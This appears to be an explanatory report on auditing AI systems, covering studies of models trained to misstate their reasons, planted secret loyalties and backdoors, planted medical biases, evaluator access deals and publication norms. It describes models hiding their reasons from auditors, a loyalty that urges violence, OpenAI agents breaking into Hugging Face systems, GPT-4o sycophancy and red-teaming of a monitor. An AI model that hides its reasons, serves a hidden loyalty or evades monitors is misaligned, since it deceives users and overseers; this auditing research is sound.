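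Methods that use a model's internals have more often outperformed black-box methods on narrower tasks, although *Telling FIBS* (2026) describes the overall record as mixed. Probes, which read a property from a model's activations, have matched or beaten black-box monitors at detecting some kinds of lying. But a probe's maker chooses in advance what it should detect, whereas an AuditBench investigator has to work out what to look for. Training can also weaken the signals that monitors rely on.

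### When a model misstates its reasons

Questioning a model works best when its answers are informative. In *Pando*, Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) varied how informative the answers were. They trained 720 small models to make yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to buy a car, from ten listed details. Each model followed a hidden rule that used one to four of those details. A third of the models learned to explain their real rule, a third to give no explanation, and a third to cite details that played no part in the decision. The models that cited the wrong details resemble the lender whose explanation leaves out the district.

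An AI auditor saw ten of a model's decisions and had to predict others. When the model explained itself honestly, inspecting its internals gave no advantage over asking it. When the explanations were missing or misleading, the best white-box methods, which estimate how much each detail affects the decision, raised the auditor's accuracy by 3 to 5 percentage points. Sparse autoencoders gave no reliable benefit, apparently because they mostly reflected what was in the application rather than which parts decided the outcome.

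Zhong and colleagues also proved a limit on how much internals can add:

gain in accuracy ≤ √(I / 2)

Here, I is the information that a reading of the model's internals adds about a new decision, beyond what the auditor already knows from past decisions, the model's explanation and the details of the new case. It is measured in nats (1 nat is about 1.44 bits). If I is 0.02, the gain can be at most √(0.02/2) = 0.1, or 10 percentage points. If the model has already explained its rule fully and honestly, I is close to zero and so is the gain. Auditors therefore have the most to gain from internals when the designer has made the explanations misleading, though current methods obtain only a small part of that benefit.

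The rules were simple and the auditor's task was well defined, so the small gains are discouraging. Part of the problem may be how Zhong and colleagues trained the models. The original versions had become worse at conversation, and their written reasoning looked unnatural. In *How to train your model organism*, Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026) retrained 80 of the car-buying models with the same hidden rules but a gentler method. The *logit lens*, a tool that translates activity in the middle of a network into words, had shown no reliable benefit in the original test. After retraining, it improved more at exposing a model's rule when that model's general abilities had recovered more.

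### Planted loyalties

A model with a *secret loyalty* serves a particular person or organisation while appearing to work normally. An employee could plant such a loyalty without the company's knowledge, and the company would then have good reason to help the auditors.

Lamerton and Roger trained Qwen models of three sizes to be loyal to one politician. If a user held extreme views and acting on them would benefit the politician, the models encouraged the user to commit violence or sabotage. Otherwise they behaved like ordinary assistants. In test conversations with such users, the loyalty appeared about 70% of the time. When the researchers substituted a different politician, it appeared at most once in 100 conversations.

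They then tried five kinds of black-box questioning. Auditors who did not know the politician's name never detected the loyalty, even when they knew what sort of user would trigger it. Auditors who knew the name achieved 17% at best, and still found nothing with many techniques. An automated auditor that held longer conversations also couldn't reliably tell the loyal models from ordinary ones unless it knew both the politician and the trigger.

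An auditor who had a list of the possible politicians and triggers could test every combination, but with 50 of each and 20 conversations per combination, that would take 50,000 conversations. The list is often shorter in a discrimination audit, because the law names the groups it protects. Testing only those groups would still miss a designer who targets a group that nobody thought to list, such as the former pupils of one school in the loan example.

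Checking the training data worked better. The researchers asked another language model to rate 100 random training conversations for signs of trouble, on a scale from 1 to 5. When 12.5% of the data was harmful, seven conversations got the top rating, and five of those were harmful. When only about 3% was harmful, three got the top rating, and one of those was harmful. These numbers are small, but a single harmful example is enough to start an investigation. But the auditor has to obtain the real training data, and Lamerton and Roger warn that a more sophisticated designer might disguise it.

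The loyalty also took far more work to plant than a *backdoor*, in which a fixed trigger sets off a fixed response. Fewer than 900 examples were enough to make a model praise the politician whenever it saw a certain phrase, while the loyalty took about 60,000 conversations. A well-funded designer could still do the extra work to get the more flexible scheme.

Lamerton and Roger didn't test white-box methods, but suggest these may succeed where questioning fails, since simple probes have detected some backdoors. *AI Integrity* (2026) likewise calls black-box tests inadequate and recommends combining internal checks with audits of the training data. In AuditBench, internal checks did worse than ordinary chat on the models most strongly trained not to confess, which is a reason to be cautious about relying on those checks alone.

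### Planted biases in medical models

Wang and colleagues planted demographic biases in a model that answers medical questions. Some versions favoured a diagnosis of rheumatoid arthritis for women, some chose more aggressive treatment for young patients, and some chose lower doses for Asian patients. The researchers trained each version on which answer to pick but not on how to justify it.

An AI auditor received ten of a model's biased answers. It then questioned the model and could request readings of its internals. A judge scored the auditor's description of the bias from 1 to 5. Across 163 models, racial bias was the easiest to identify, then gender bias, then age bias. All three white-box tools helped with racial bias, but honesty steering lowered the average score for age bias by 0.21 points.

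Auditors without white-box tools scored higher on models that mentioned the patient's group more often in their written reasoning (correlation 0.79). These models had not learned to hide their reasons, but a malicious designer could train a model not to mention the patient's race. The ten biased answers also helped the auditor, and an ordinary hospital inspector would not have them.

All these experiments used models that researchers had altered for the test. Sheshadri and colleagues caution that such narrow training may leave clear traces, which would make planted behaviours easier to find than ones that arise naturally. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) describes it as unclear whether a tool's measured benefits carry over to natural behaviours. This objection has less force here than in most safety research, because a malicious designer also plants the behaviour. But a real designer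 could test the model against published auditing tools and adjust it until it passed. These tests also provide little evidence about whether inspection would find an accidental bias that a discriminatory designer left in place, because nobody planted it.

### Algorithms as evidence

A court hearing a discrimination case needs to know how decisions were reached, but human decisions leave little to examine. A loan officer may not know why an application seemed weak, and she can't judge it afresh with only the applicant's ethnicity changed. An AI agent can process the same application twice with only that entry changed.

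Jon Kleinberg, Jens Ludwig, Sendhil Mullainathan and Cass Sunstein argue that algorithms can make discrimination easier to prove than it is when people decide. They develop the idea further in *Algorithms as discrimination detectors* (2020), where they write that using an algorithm requires far more specificity than human decision-making usually allows. Someone has to define what it should predict and which information it may use, and each of those choices can be questioned. They don't claim that algorithms are fair, and they concede that current uses can increase the risk of discrimination.

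They also write that the benefits "do not happen automatically". They propose regulating how organisations design algorithms and requiring detailed records of the process, which the authorities could review if someone later suspected discrimination, intended or not. Chicago Booth notes that the researchers expect resistance, since large datasets are expensive to keep and companies don't want to reveal how their algorithms work.

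For the loan agent, useful records would include:

- the past decisions used for training
- the outcome that the lender chose to predict
- the inputs it considered, including any it rejected
- each version of the agent, with the date and the name of whoever changed it
- the results of any tests for differences between groups

With these, an investigator could see who raised the deduction for district B from two points to ten, and whether any repayment data justified it. Even if the lender had kept the deduction at two points, a test report could show that someone knew about its effect and decided to keep it. Knowing about the effect isn't the same as intending it, but it would make it hard for the lender to claim ignorance.

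Records can also help expose discrimination by people, such as the staff's secret 60-point rule for district B. If the lender has to store the agent's scores alongside the final decisions, an investigator will find the applicants whom the agent approved and the staff refused. If the staff had made every decision from the start, the lender would have no agent scores to compare with theirs.

Much of this works for opaque agents too, because an investigator can rerun a stored neural network without understanding it. With a legible agent, the investigator can also see which factor caused the difference. But every part of the scheme depends on honest and complete records. A designer who expects an investigation has a motive to log only the innocent-looking tests, so the rules would need penalties for missing records as well as for discrimination.

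### Who is allowed to look

Article 92 of the EU's AI Act lets the European Commission evaluate general-purpose AI models in certain circumstances and request access to them, including their source code. Illinois also has an audit law, but its audits do not begin until 2028. In the meantime, outside researchers mostly need the developer's agreement to examine the most advanced American models.

Until recently, such agreements tended to be narrow. In 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI tested each other's leading models, but only those already available to the public. To assess Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, the non-profit evaluator METR used five passages missing from the public version, a draft of the company's internal review, and answers to more than two dozen questions, according to its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*. Such material lets a reviewer check the company's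 reasoning, but the company produced nearly all of it.

In September 2026, Anthropic pledged to accept *embedded evaluators*, outside researchers who work inside a company with access similar to an employee's. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to do the same. That month, both companies also signed a White House accord that commits them to independent auditors. As Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* points out, these commitments are all voluntary.

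By mid-October, Anthropic had given six METR employees company hardware, office space and access to internal systems, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. They could not access customer data, legally privileged information or the model's architecture. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings but can require narrow redactions. METR may publicly dispute these redactions without revealing what they cover.

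Other evaluators get less access. Anthropic plans three tiers, and evaluators in the lowest conduct narrow investigations and need approval to publish. Embedded evaluators also may not be fully independent. The first at Anthropic was the consultancy Accenture, which Anthropic pays directly and which already ran a joint business group with it. Tom's Guide cites an open letter in which a group of evaluators argues that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess.

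OpenAI announced its own arrangements on November 16, in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. The four assessors have different tasks and different terms:

| Assessor | What it examines | Limits |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could covertly work against their developers' intentions, and whether safeguards would notice | Four months; OpenAI may withhold some information and chooses which staff take part in interviews |
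| Goodfire | Models during training, with interpretability tools | Works mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, but will publish findings |
| METR | Alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Narrower than METR had proposed |
| Transluce | OpenAI's own tests of alignment after training | Six weeks; only models, documents and staff that OpenAI has approved |

Most of the tasks come from ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, and most of the limits come from Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* confirms the six weeks on site.

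NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) describes the programme as much more restrictive than the access Altman had offered. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz praises the choice of assessors in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) but reaches the same conclusion. Mother Jones, whose parent organisation has sued OpenAI, is the harshest critic. Assessors still get far more access than customers do. According to ITPro, OpenAI says that they can receive source code, training data and unfinished versions of models, depending on what each evaluation needs.

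Good access is of limited use without time. After OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face in July, outside investigators spent a total of six days on site. Mother Jones reports that they had so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, whose work one investigator described as often wrong, overconfident or missing key details. A longer visit with a narrower aim was more productive. METR reports that one of its employees and one from Redwood Research, another safety organisation, spent three weeks attacking OpenAI's system for monitoring its own agents and found several new weaknesses.

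All these arrangements suit a company that wants to find its own mistakes, or a loyalty that a dishonest employee planted in its model. They are much weaker against a company that is itself the malicious designer. Apollo's task, for example, does not cover a model that faithfully carries out its developer's secret policy. An evaluator with access to the training data might come across such a policy anyway, but the company selects the evaluators and sets the terms.

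The pledges also cover only a few developers of very advanced models. A lender with a discriminatory loan agent has no embedded evaluator and no reason to invite one. A regulator or court would have to force it to open its records. OpenAI may face this kind of scrutiny too, since California sued the company the same week OpenAI announced its four assessors.

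## How do researchers weigh misuse against oversight?

An auditor who can't get access to a lender's agent gains nothing from a better way of reading it, while the lender can use the same tool on the day someone releases it. So the balance of good and harm depends on who can use a tool as well as on how well it works. A rough formula makes the comparison explicit:

net benefit = (G × s) − (H × r)

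Here G is the harm that overseers could prevent with the tool if they could inspect every system, and s is the share of systems they are allowed to inspect. H is the extra harm that bad designers could do with the tool if none of them had another way to do it, and r is the share who have no other way. The product rH is the tool's marginal risk.

Suppose someone releases software that reads the reasons of loan agents. With access to every lender, inspectors could use it to stop 1,000 unfair refusals a year. Bad lenders could use it to cause 400 more if they had no other method. Inspectors may examine 30% of agents, and 10% of bad lenders lack another method:

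(1,000 × 0.30) − (400 × 0.10) = 300 − 40 = 260

Now suppose the lenders win a court case, and inspectors may examine only 3% of agents:

(1,000 × 0.03) − (400 × 0.10) = 30 − 40 = −10

The release now does slightly more harm than good, although the software is the same. With these invented numbers, the harm and the good are equal when inspectors can examine 4% of agents.

The share of bad designers who have no other method can also reverse the result. If companies blocked harmful prompts and harmful fine-tuning so well that this share reached 80%, the second product would rise to 320, more than the 300 that inspectors gain at 30% access. Better defences against other methods would reduce the total harm, but interpretability would account for a larger share of the harm that remains.

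The formula can overstate the benefit of oversight because it assumes that inspectors reach bad lenders as often as good ones. If lenders with something to hide keep inspectors out, the 30% will include few of them. But the formula also leaves out honest developers who read and repair their own agents without an inspector, as Delfosse and colleagues did with Pong.

No one has measured any of the four quantities for real lenders, and experiments offer only hints. In AuditBench, tools for reading a model's internals helped an AI auditor only a little on the easiest models and hurt its performance on harder ones, so G may currently be small. In AxBench, prompting did better than the steering methods tested, which suggests that r is small for language models. H is the hardest to estimate because doing so requires knowing what bad designers would do with a tool they might not want to admit using.

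It is still unclear whether G is positive or negative. Barez and colleagues write that many studies assume, largely without testing it, that understanding a model makes it safer. They describe a hypothetical safety team that examines the 1,000 internal features most relevant to malicious behaviour, finds none that causes deception, and concludes that the model is safer. But a feature with a harmless-sounding description could still cause deception. An inspector who made the same mistake with a loan agent would give a discriminatory lender a clean report, which could be worse than no inspection.

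### Misuse and faster progress

Much of the argument over whether to publish interpretability research concerns the danger that understanding AI systems better will help companies build more powerful ones sooner, rather than the danger of misuse. AI safety researchers call this advancing *capabilities*. Many of them fear that AI will become too powerful to control before anyone knows how to align it. On that view, a discovery that speeds up progress can do harm even if everyone who uses it means well. Shi and colleagues list this acceleration and dual use as separate risks of interpretability.

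People worried about AI capabilities and people worried about misuse can rank the same research in opposite orders. Some who worry about capabilities regard steering as one of the safer kinds of work, because it gives people control over what a model values and does little to make the model more capable. A designer who wants a biased model wants that same control. A discovery about how networks keep track of long documents might speed up AI a great deal, but it would be no use to a lender who wants to turn away people from district B. So a good argument for publishing that addresses one concern may be irrelevant to the other, or even be a reason not to publish.

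### Whether to publish

In *The Defender's Advantage of Interpretability*, Marius Hobbhahn, who later co-founded Apollo Research, argues that many forms of interpretability help with alignment more than they help to make AI more powerful. He borrows the idea from biosecurity, where some protective measures, such as better ventilation, don't require anyone to develop a dangerous new ability, while others depend on knowledge that could also help someone make a worse virus. He thinks these forms of interpretability are more like ventilation.

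He thinks general methods for understanding networks have the clearest advantage, while a detailed account of one narrow phenomenon may have almost none. He is most wary of findings that help people improve a system without understanding why it improves. His example is scaling laws, which predict how much better a model will get with more data and computing power but don't explain what it has learned.

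His argument needs a further step before it applies to misuse. He counts anything that helps with alignment as a gain for the defenders. But a method for giving a model chosen values helps whoever chooses them, and West and Aydin's paradox is that better alignment may make a model easier to invert.

In April 2023, Hobbhahn and Lawrence Chan argued more cautiously that there is no general answer, and that the decision should depend on how much the work helps alignment compared with capabilities. They recommended first showing work that could greatly advance capabilities to a few trusted people and organisations, and publishing the rest widely. They also warned against being reassured by past experience. A few decisions will probably account for most of the impact, so publishing five minor results without harm tells a researcher little about the risk of publishing a major one. And interpretability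 may have done little for capabilities so far only because it doesn't work very well yet.

Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute supports interpretability research, and thinks secrecy is much more urgent for direct work on capabilities. In *If interpretability research goes well, it may get dangerous* (2023), he guessed that the field was not yet close to insights that would greatly advance AI, and that keeping its research private would slow its growth. But he expects that if the research succeeds well enough to matter, researchers will stumble on serious improvements to capabilities before they make AI safe. He argues that they should keep that kind of work private and share it only within a network of people from different organisations who have promised not to use it to build more powerful systems.

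Some commenters on Soares's post dispute how much would be lost through secrecy. One points out that interpretability consists of tools as well as ideas, and that tools improve because thousands of people use them, complain about them and make small changes. This commenter would accept AI being six months further along in five years if everyone could then look inside their models fairly easily. Another notes that the researchers who choose to hold back will be the ones who worry about safety, so people who worry less will make the fastest progress.

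Other critics doubt that there is much to keep secret. They point out that few people work on interpretability compared with capabilities, and that most advances have come from trial and error and larger models. A model built to be readable also often performs worse than an ordinary one, so a company that only wants performance has little reason to copy it. These points were reasonable when made in 2023, but they describe a field that was still weak. Hobbhahn and Chan's warning applies here because a tool that can reliably expose a hidden loyalty might also show engineers how to improve the model.

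Regulators, reporters and the lawyers of rejected applicants most need to find discrimination in a loan agent, but hardly any of them would belong to a trusted network of AI safety researchers. Restricting the tool to that network would therefore keep it from both bad lenders and the people trying to catch them. In the formula, this lowers both products, but mostly the first if bad lenders have other methods anyway.

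### Hungry Hungry Hippos

Hungry Hungry Hippos (H3), a design for language models published in December 2022, is a test case for the disagreement about capabilities. Ordinary language models use *attention*, which compares each word with the others in the text, so the work grows as n², where n is the text's length. H3 relies mainly on a *state space model*, for which the work grows only as n log n. If a text grows from 1,000 words to 10,000, attention takes 100 times as much work and the state space model about 13 times as much.

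The H3 paper credits an Anthropic interpretability study as an inspiration. That study described *induction heads*, parts of a model that look for an earlier appearance of the current word and predict that whatever word followed it then will follow it again. If "Harry Potter" appeared earlier in the text, an induction head will suggest "Potter" the next time "Harry" appears. Hyena, a later design, built on H3 and drew on the same study.

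Some people took H3 as proof that interpretability speeds up AI. It had helped prompt Chan and Hobbhahn to write about publication, but Chan thought it should change few minds. As far as he knew in 2023, no improvement that its inventors credited to interpretability had reached a leading model. Ideas for building extra structure into networks usually stop helping once models get large enough. But he added that if few improvements last, a handful of failures is weak evidence about the next one, and a single lasting success could have a very large effect.

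In *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* (2025), the Stanford linguist Christopher Potts counts H3 as a success for interpretability. He also lists a later design called Based and a 2013 image classifier that its makers improved with a method for seeing which parts of a picture mattered. Potts was defending the field against the charge that it never improves anything, so he had a reason to count generously. He also includes informal analysis of how networks behave, which many people wouldn't call interpretability.

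Potts was much less positive about safety. His example is from 2025, when OpenAI's GPT-4o became extremely sycophantic. As far as the public knows, people noticed the problem from the model's behaviour, and OpenAI fixed it by changing the later stages of training and the system prompt, without having to find the responsible part of the network. If Potts is right on both counts, interpretability had by then done more for capabilities than for safety, which is the outcome Soares feared. However, Potts wrote before AuditBench and some other recent auditing experiments, and he still expected interpretability to help with safety in the long run.

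H3 shows that interpretability can inspire a new design, but not that leading AI systems arrived any sooner. It also provides almost no evidence about misuse, because a more efficient way to process long texts doesn't give a discriminatory designer a means to discriminate.

### The case against secrecy

Computer security researchers have had this argument for much longer. *Security by obscurity* means protecting a system by hiding how it works. Hall, Mundahl and Park (2025), in *The Pitfalls of "Security by Obscurity"*, explain why most security researchers reject it and ask what AI researchers can learn from them.

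The principle dates from 1883, when Auguste Kerckhoffs wrote that a military cipher should stay secure even if the enemy steals the machine. Claude Shannon later advised designers to assume that the enemy knows the system. Hall and colleagues concede that hiding a well-built system can make it slightly harder to attack. Secrecy becomes a problem when it is the main protection, because designers feel safer than they are and nobody outside can tell them about their mistakes.

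If researchers don't publish a flaw, an attacker may still find it, and other designers will keep making the same mistake. Security conferences therefore publish *attack papers*, which describe how to break a system, and expect them to offer a wider lesson or a fix.

Hall and colleagues illustrate this with anonymised data. Around the turn of the century, companies and governments released records such as film-viewing histories after removing people's names, assuming that nobody could then identify them. Critics had doubts early on, but organisations took them seriously only after researchers matched the records to real people. These attacks led to better practice and to differential privacy, a mathematical way of limiting what anyone can learn about one person from a dataset, but nobody could take back the data already released.

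The same reasoning supports publishing methods for finding bias. If a hiring model uses college as a proxy for race, withholding the detection method leaves the proxy in place. An employer who likes the result can still find the proxy by simple testing, but applicants are less likely to find it because they see only their own results.

Hall and colleagues, drawing on the security expert Bruce Schneier, point out that publishing code helps only if people study it and developers fix the problems this reveals. A lender could publish its formula, for example, without anyone reading it.

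### When nobody can patch the flaw

Security researchers usually handle a new flaw through *coordinated disclosure*. They tell the developer privately, allow time for a fix, and then publish. The alternative, *full disclosure*, gives everyone the details at once, including attackers who can use them before a fix exists.

Coordinated disclosure works best when the developer can fix every copy of a model. A company can do this if it runs the model on its own servers, but not if it has released the weights. When Vetter and colleagues found a feature in Gemma 3 that made most of its answers misaligned, Google could have trained a more resistant successor, but that wouldn't have fixed the copies people had already downloaded. Hall and colleagues cite Sam Marks's suggestion that AI may therefore have more in common with biosecurity, where vulnerabilities are also hard to fix. Researchers who find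 a vulnerability in a model with released weights may have good reason to wait longer before publishing or to leave out more detail.

Steering is meant to change a model's behaviour, so when someone uses it to make a model biased, there is often no flaw to fix. The closest comparison in security is with privacy tools such as encrypted messaging and Tor, a network that hides who is visiting a website. The security community has overwhelmingly supported these tools, even though criminals use them, because the same features protect dissidents and journalists. Hall and colleagues call the parallel limited. One reason for caution is that encrypted messaging gives ordinary people some protection from more powerful ones, whereas steering gives power to whoever controls the model.

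It may also be unclear whom to warn. A flaw in an AI system can affect the developer, the owners of the training data and the people described in it, and their interests may conflict. Hall and colleagues give the example of a model that has memorised private records. Discrimination makes the choice harder because the developer may be the culprit. If a researcher finds that a lender has deliberately raised the deduction for district B, telling the lender first gives it three months to delete the evidence. It would be better to tell a regulator first, and the lender once the records are safe.

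Researchers who find such problems also take risks. Hall and colleagues report that the terms of service of many prominent AI tools forbid or discourage the necessary testing, and that developers have told some researchers to remove parts of their findings. Security researchers faced similar treatment for decades and sometimes still do, although many companies now pay for reports of flaws.

### Disclosure in interpretability research

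Barez and colleagues argue that dual use calls for care in how people deploy and evaluate interpretability methods but doesn't justify restricting the research. Open publication lets others check results, repeat experiments and find failures that would otherwise stay hidden.

Researchers still accept that some results should stay private. They should weigh the possible harm before publishing a detailed analysis of a behaviour that matters for safety, such as how a model refuses dangerous requests. If they find a weakness in a model already in use, they should work with its developer to fix it before publishing. Developers should combine several independent safeguards of different kinds and test them against attackers who know exactly how the safeguards work. Such testing applies Kerckhoffs's principle to AI. It also addresses the worry that people will evade a monitor once they know which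 features it watches, since a monitor that works only while its design is secret offers little protection.

The survey doesn't say who should decide when a result is too dangerous, or how much harm is too much. Its advice about cooperating with developers also fits honest companies better than dishonest ones. But its position is persuasive for methods that are already public. Barez and colleagues released code notebooks with worked examples of the methods they survey, which makes the methods easier for anyone to learn. Since others had already described those methods in print, withholding the notebooks would mainly have slowed down students.

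Releasing a tool, unlike publishing a paper, reduces the skill people need to use a method. A reader can learn from a paper how to compute a persona vector. Published code saves the reader a few days, and a finished vector for a particular open model can be used immediately. A program that accepts requests in plain English, like the one Barez proposed for doctors, would open the method to people who can't write code. Each step brings in more inspectors but also more bad designers, so how much to release may depend on the result. Features that are much better at repairing a model than at corrupting it are good candidates for full release.

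Researchers often record their judgement about misuse in an impact statement. Delfosse and colleagues gave it a sentence or two, as did Jørgensen and Hansen. These statements can't represent the whole field, but they share the weakness of naming a possible misuse without comparing it with what a malicious or discriminatory designer could already do.

A more useful statement would address the quantities in the formula. For a new steering method, it could report how well the method produces a harmful behaviour compared with a prompt or cheap fine-tuning, what each costs, and how easily a user would notice. It could also identify who is likely to use the method for inspection and what access they would need. Researchers who have just built the method already have most of the equipment for the first comparison. The main objection is that this comparison requires producing the harmful behaviour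 and perhaps publishing a recipe for it, so some results might be shared only with the developer.

Statements about safety need the same precision. Barez and colleagues recommend that researchers say how much of a model they examined and with what tools. Others can check and extend a claim such as "We found no deception among the most influential tenth of the connections", whereas "the model contains no deception" goes well beyond the evidence. Hall and colleagues similarly ask AI developers to describe clearly the threats that a system does not protect against.

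### What to tell the public, users and auditors

Information about how a system works can be shared with some people without being published to everyone. Weller discusses COMPAS, a commercial system that helps American judges predict whether a prisoner will reoffend. He thinks prisoners should at least be able to learn why the system reached its prediction about them, so that they can check and challenge it, but he asks whether full publication would go too far. Bulgaria had recently passed a law requiring much government software to be open source, on the grounds that taxpayers had paid for it.

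He gives several reasons for hesitating. One is gaming, which Hall and colleagues link to Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being a good measure once people treat it as a target. They know of no good equivalent in security research, where publishing a design doesn't normally make the system less useful for its purpose.

How much gaming matters depends on the rule. If a lender publishes that it rewards people for paying off old debts, some applicants will do so, and that is fine. If it publishes that it favours customers of a certain bank branch, people will open accounts there, and the branch will stop predicting who repays. But that rule deserves suspicion even without gaming, because the branch may be a proxy for where people live.

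More information can also leave everyone worse off without any cheating. Weller's example is a road network. Six cars divide evenly between two routes. Each route has one road that takes 10 units of time per car using it, and one that takes 50 units plus 1 per car, so every trip takes:

(10 × 3) + (50 + 3) = 83

Then all the drivers learn about a short link between the two routes. Each driver picks the quickest path, and four cars end up on each of the roads that slow down most in traffic. The trips now take longer:

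(10 × 4) + (50 + 2) = 92

In the traffic example, every driver had accurate information and nobody meant any harm. This is a reason not to assume that more transparency always helps. But the example involves people competing for the same roads, so it provides little evidence of how often explaining a loan decision would have this effect.

Privacy is a more serious obstacle for auditors. Weller points out that the same person may want her own data kept private and want an explanation of a system that learned from everyone's data. An auditor who wants to compare approval rates across ethnic groups needs to know each applicant's ethnicity, which few applicants would want a lender to publish. As Hall and colleagues note, an AI system's training data shapes what it does, so an auditor who can't see the private records may miss the source of a bias.

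Weller suggests giving private information only to someone you already trust, because information gives people power. For the loan agent, that could mean the following:

| Audience | What they would receive | Why they would not receive more |
|---|---|---|
| The public | The inputs, the outcome the agent predicts, and approval rates by group | Exact weights make gaming easier |
| A rejected applicant | Her own entries, the points for each, and the total she needed | Other people's files are private |
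| An auditor | Training data, applicants' groups, and every version of the agent | The auditor could still leak private data |

The middle row is a compromise. An applicant who gets her own points can check the sum, but she can't tell whether someone in district A was treated the same way unless they compare their points. Publishing the whole formula would solve that, and the extra gaming may be worth accepting if the formula is short and its inputs are sensible.

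A discriminatory lender could abuse Weller's rule about trust by refusing to trust any auditor who seemed likely to find discrimination, so someone else has to decide who counts as trustworthy. Hall and colleagues argue that people often can't opt out of the systems that judge them and can't be expected to understand them, which is a reason to protect people through law or regulation. They compare this with civil engineering, where people cross bridges without checking the calculations because they can rely on certified engineers and public rules. The EU's AI Act has already written part of a "right to know" about such decisions into law.
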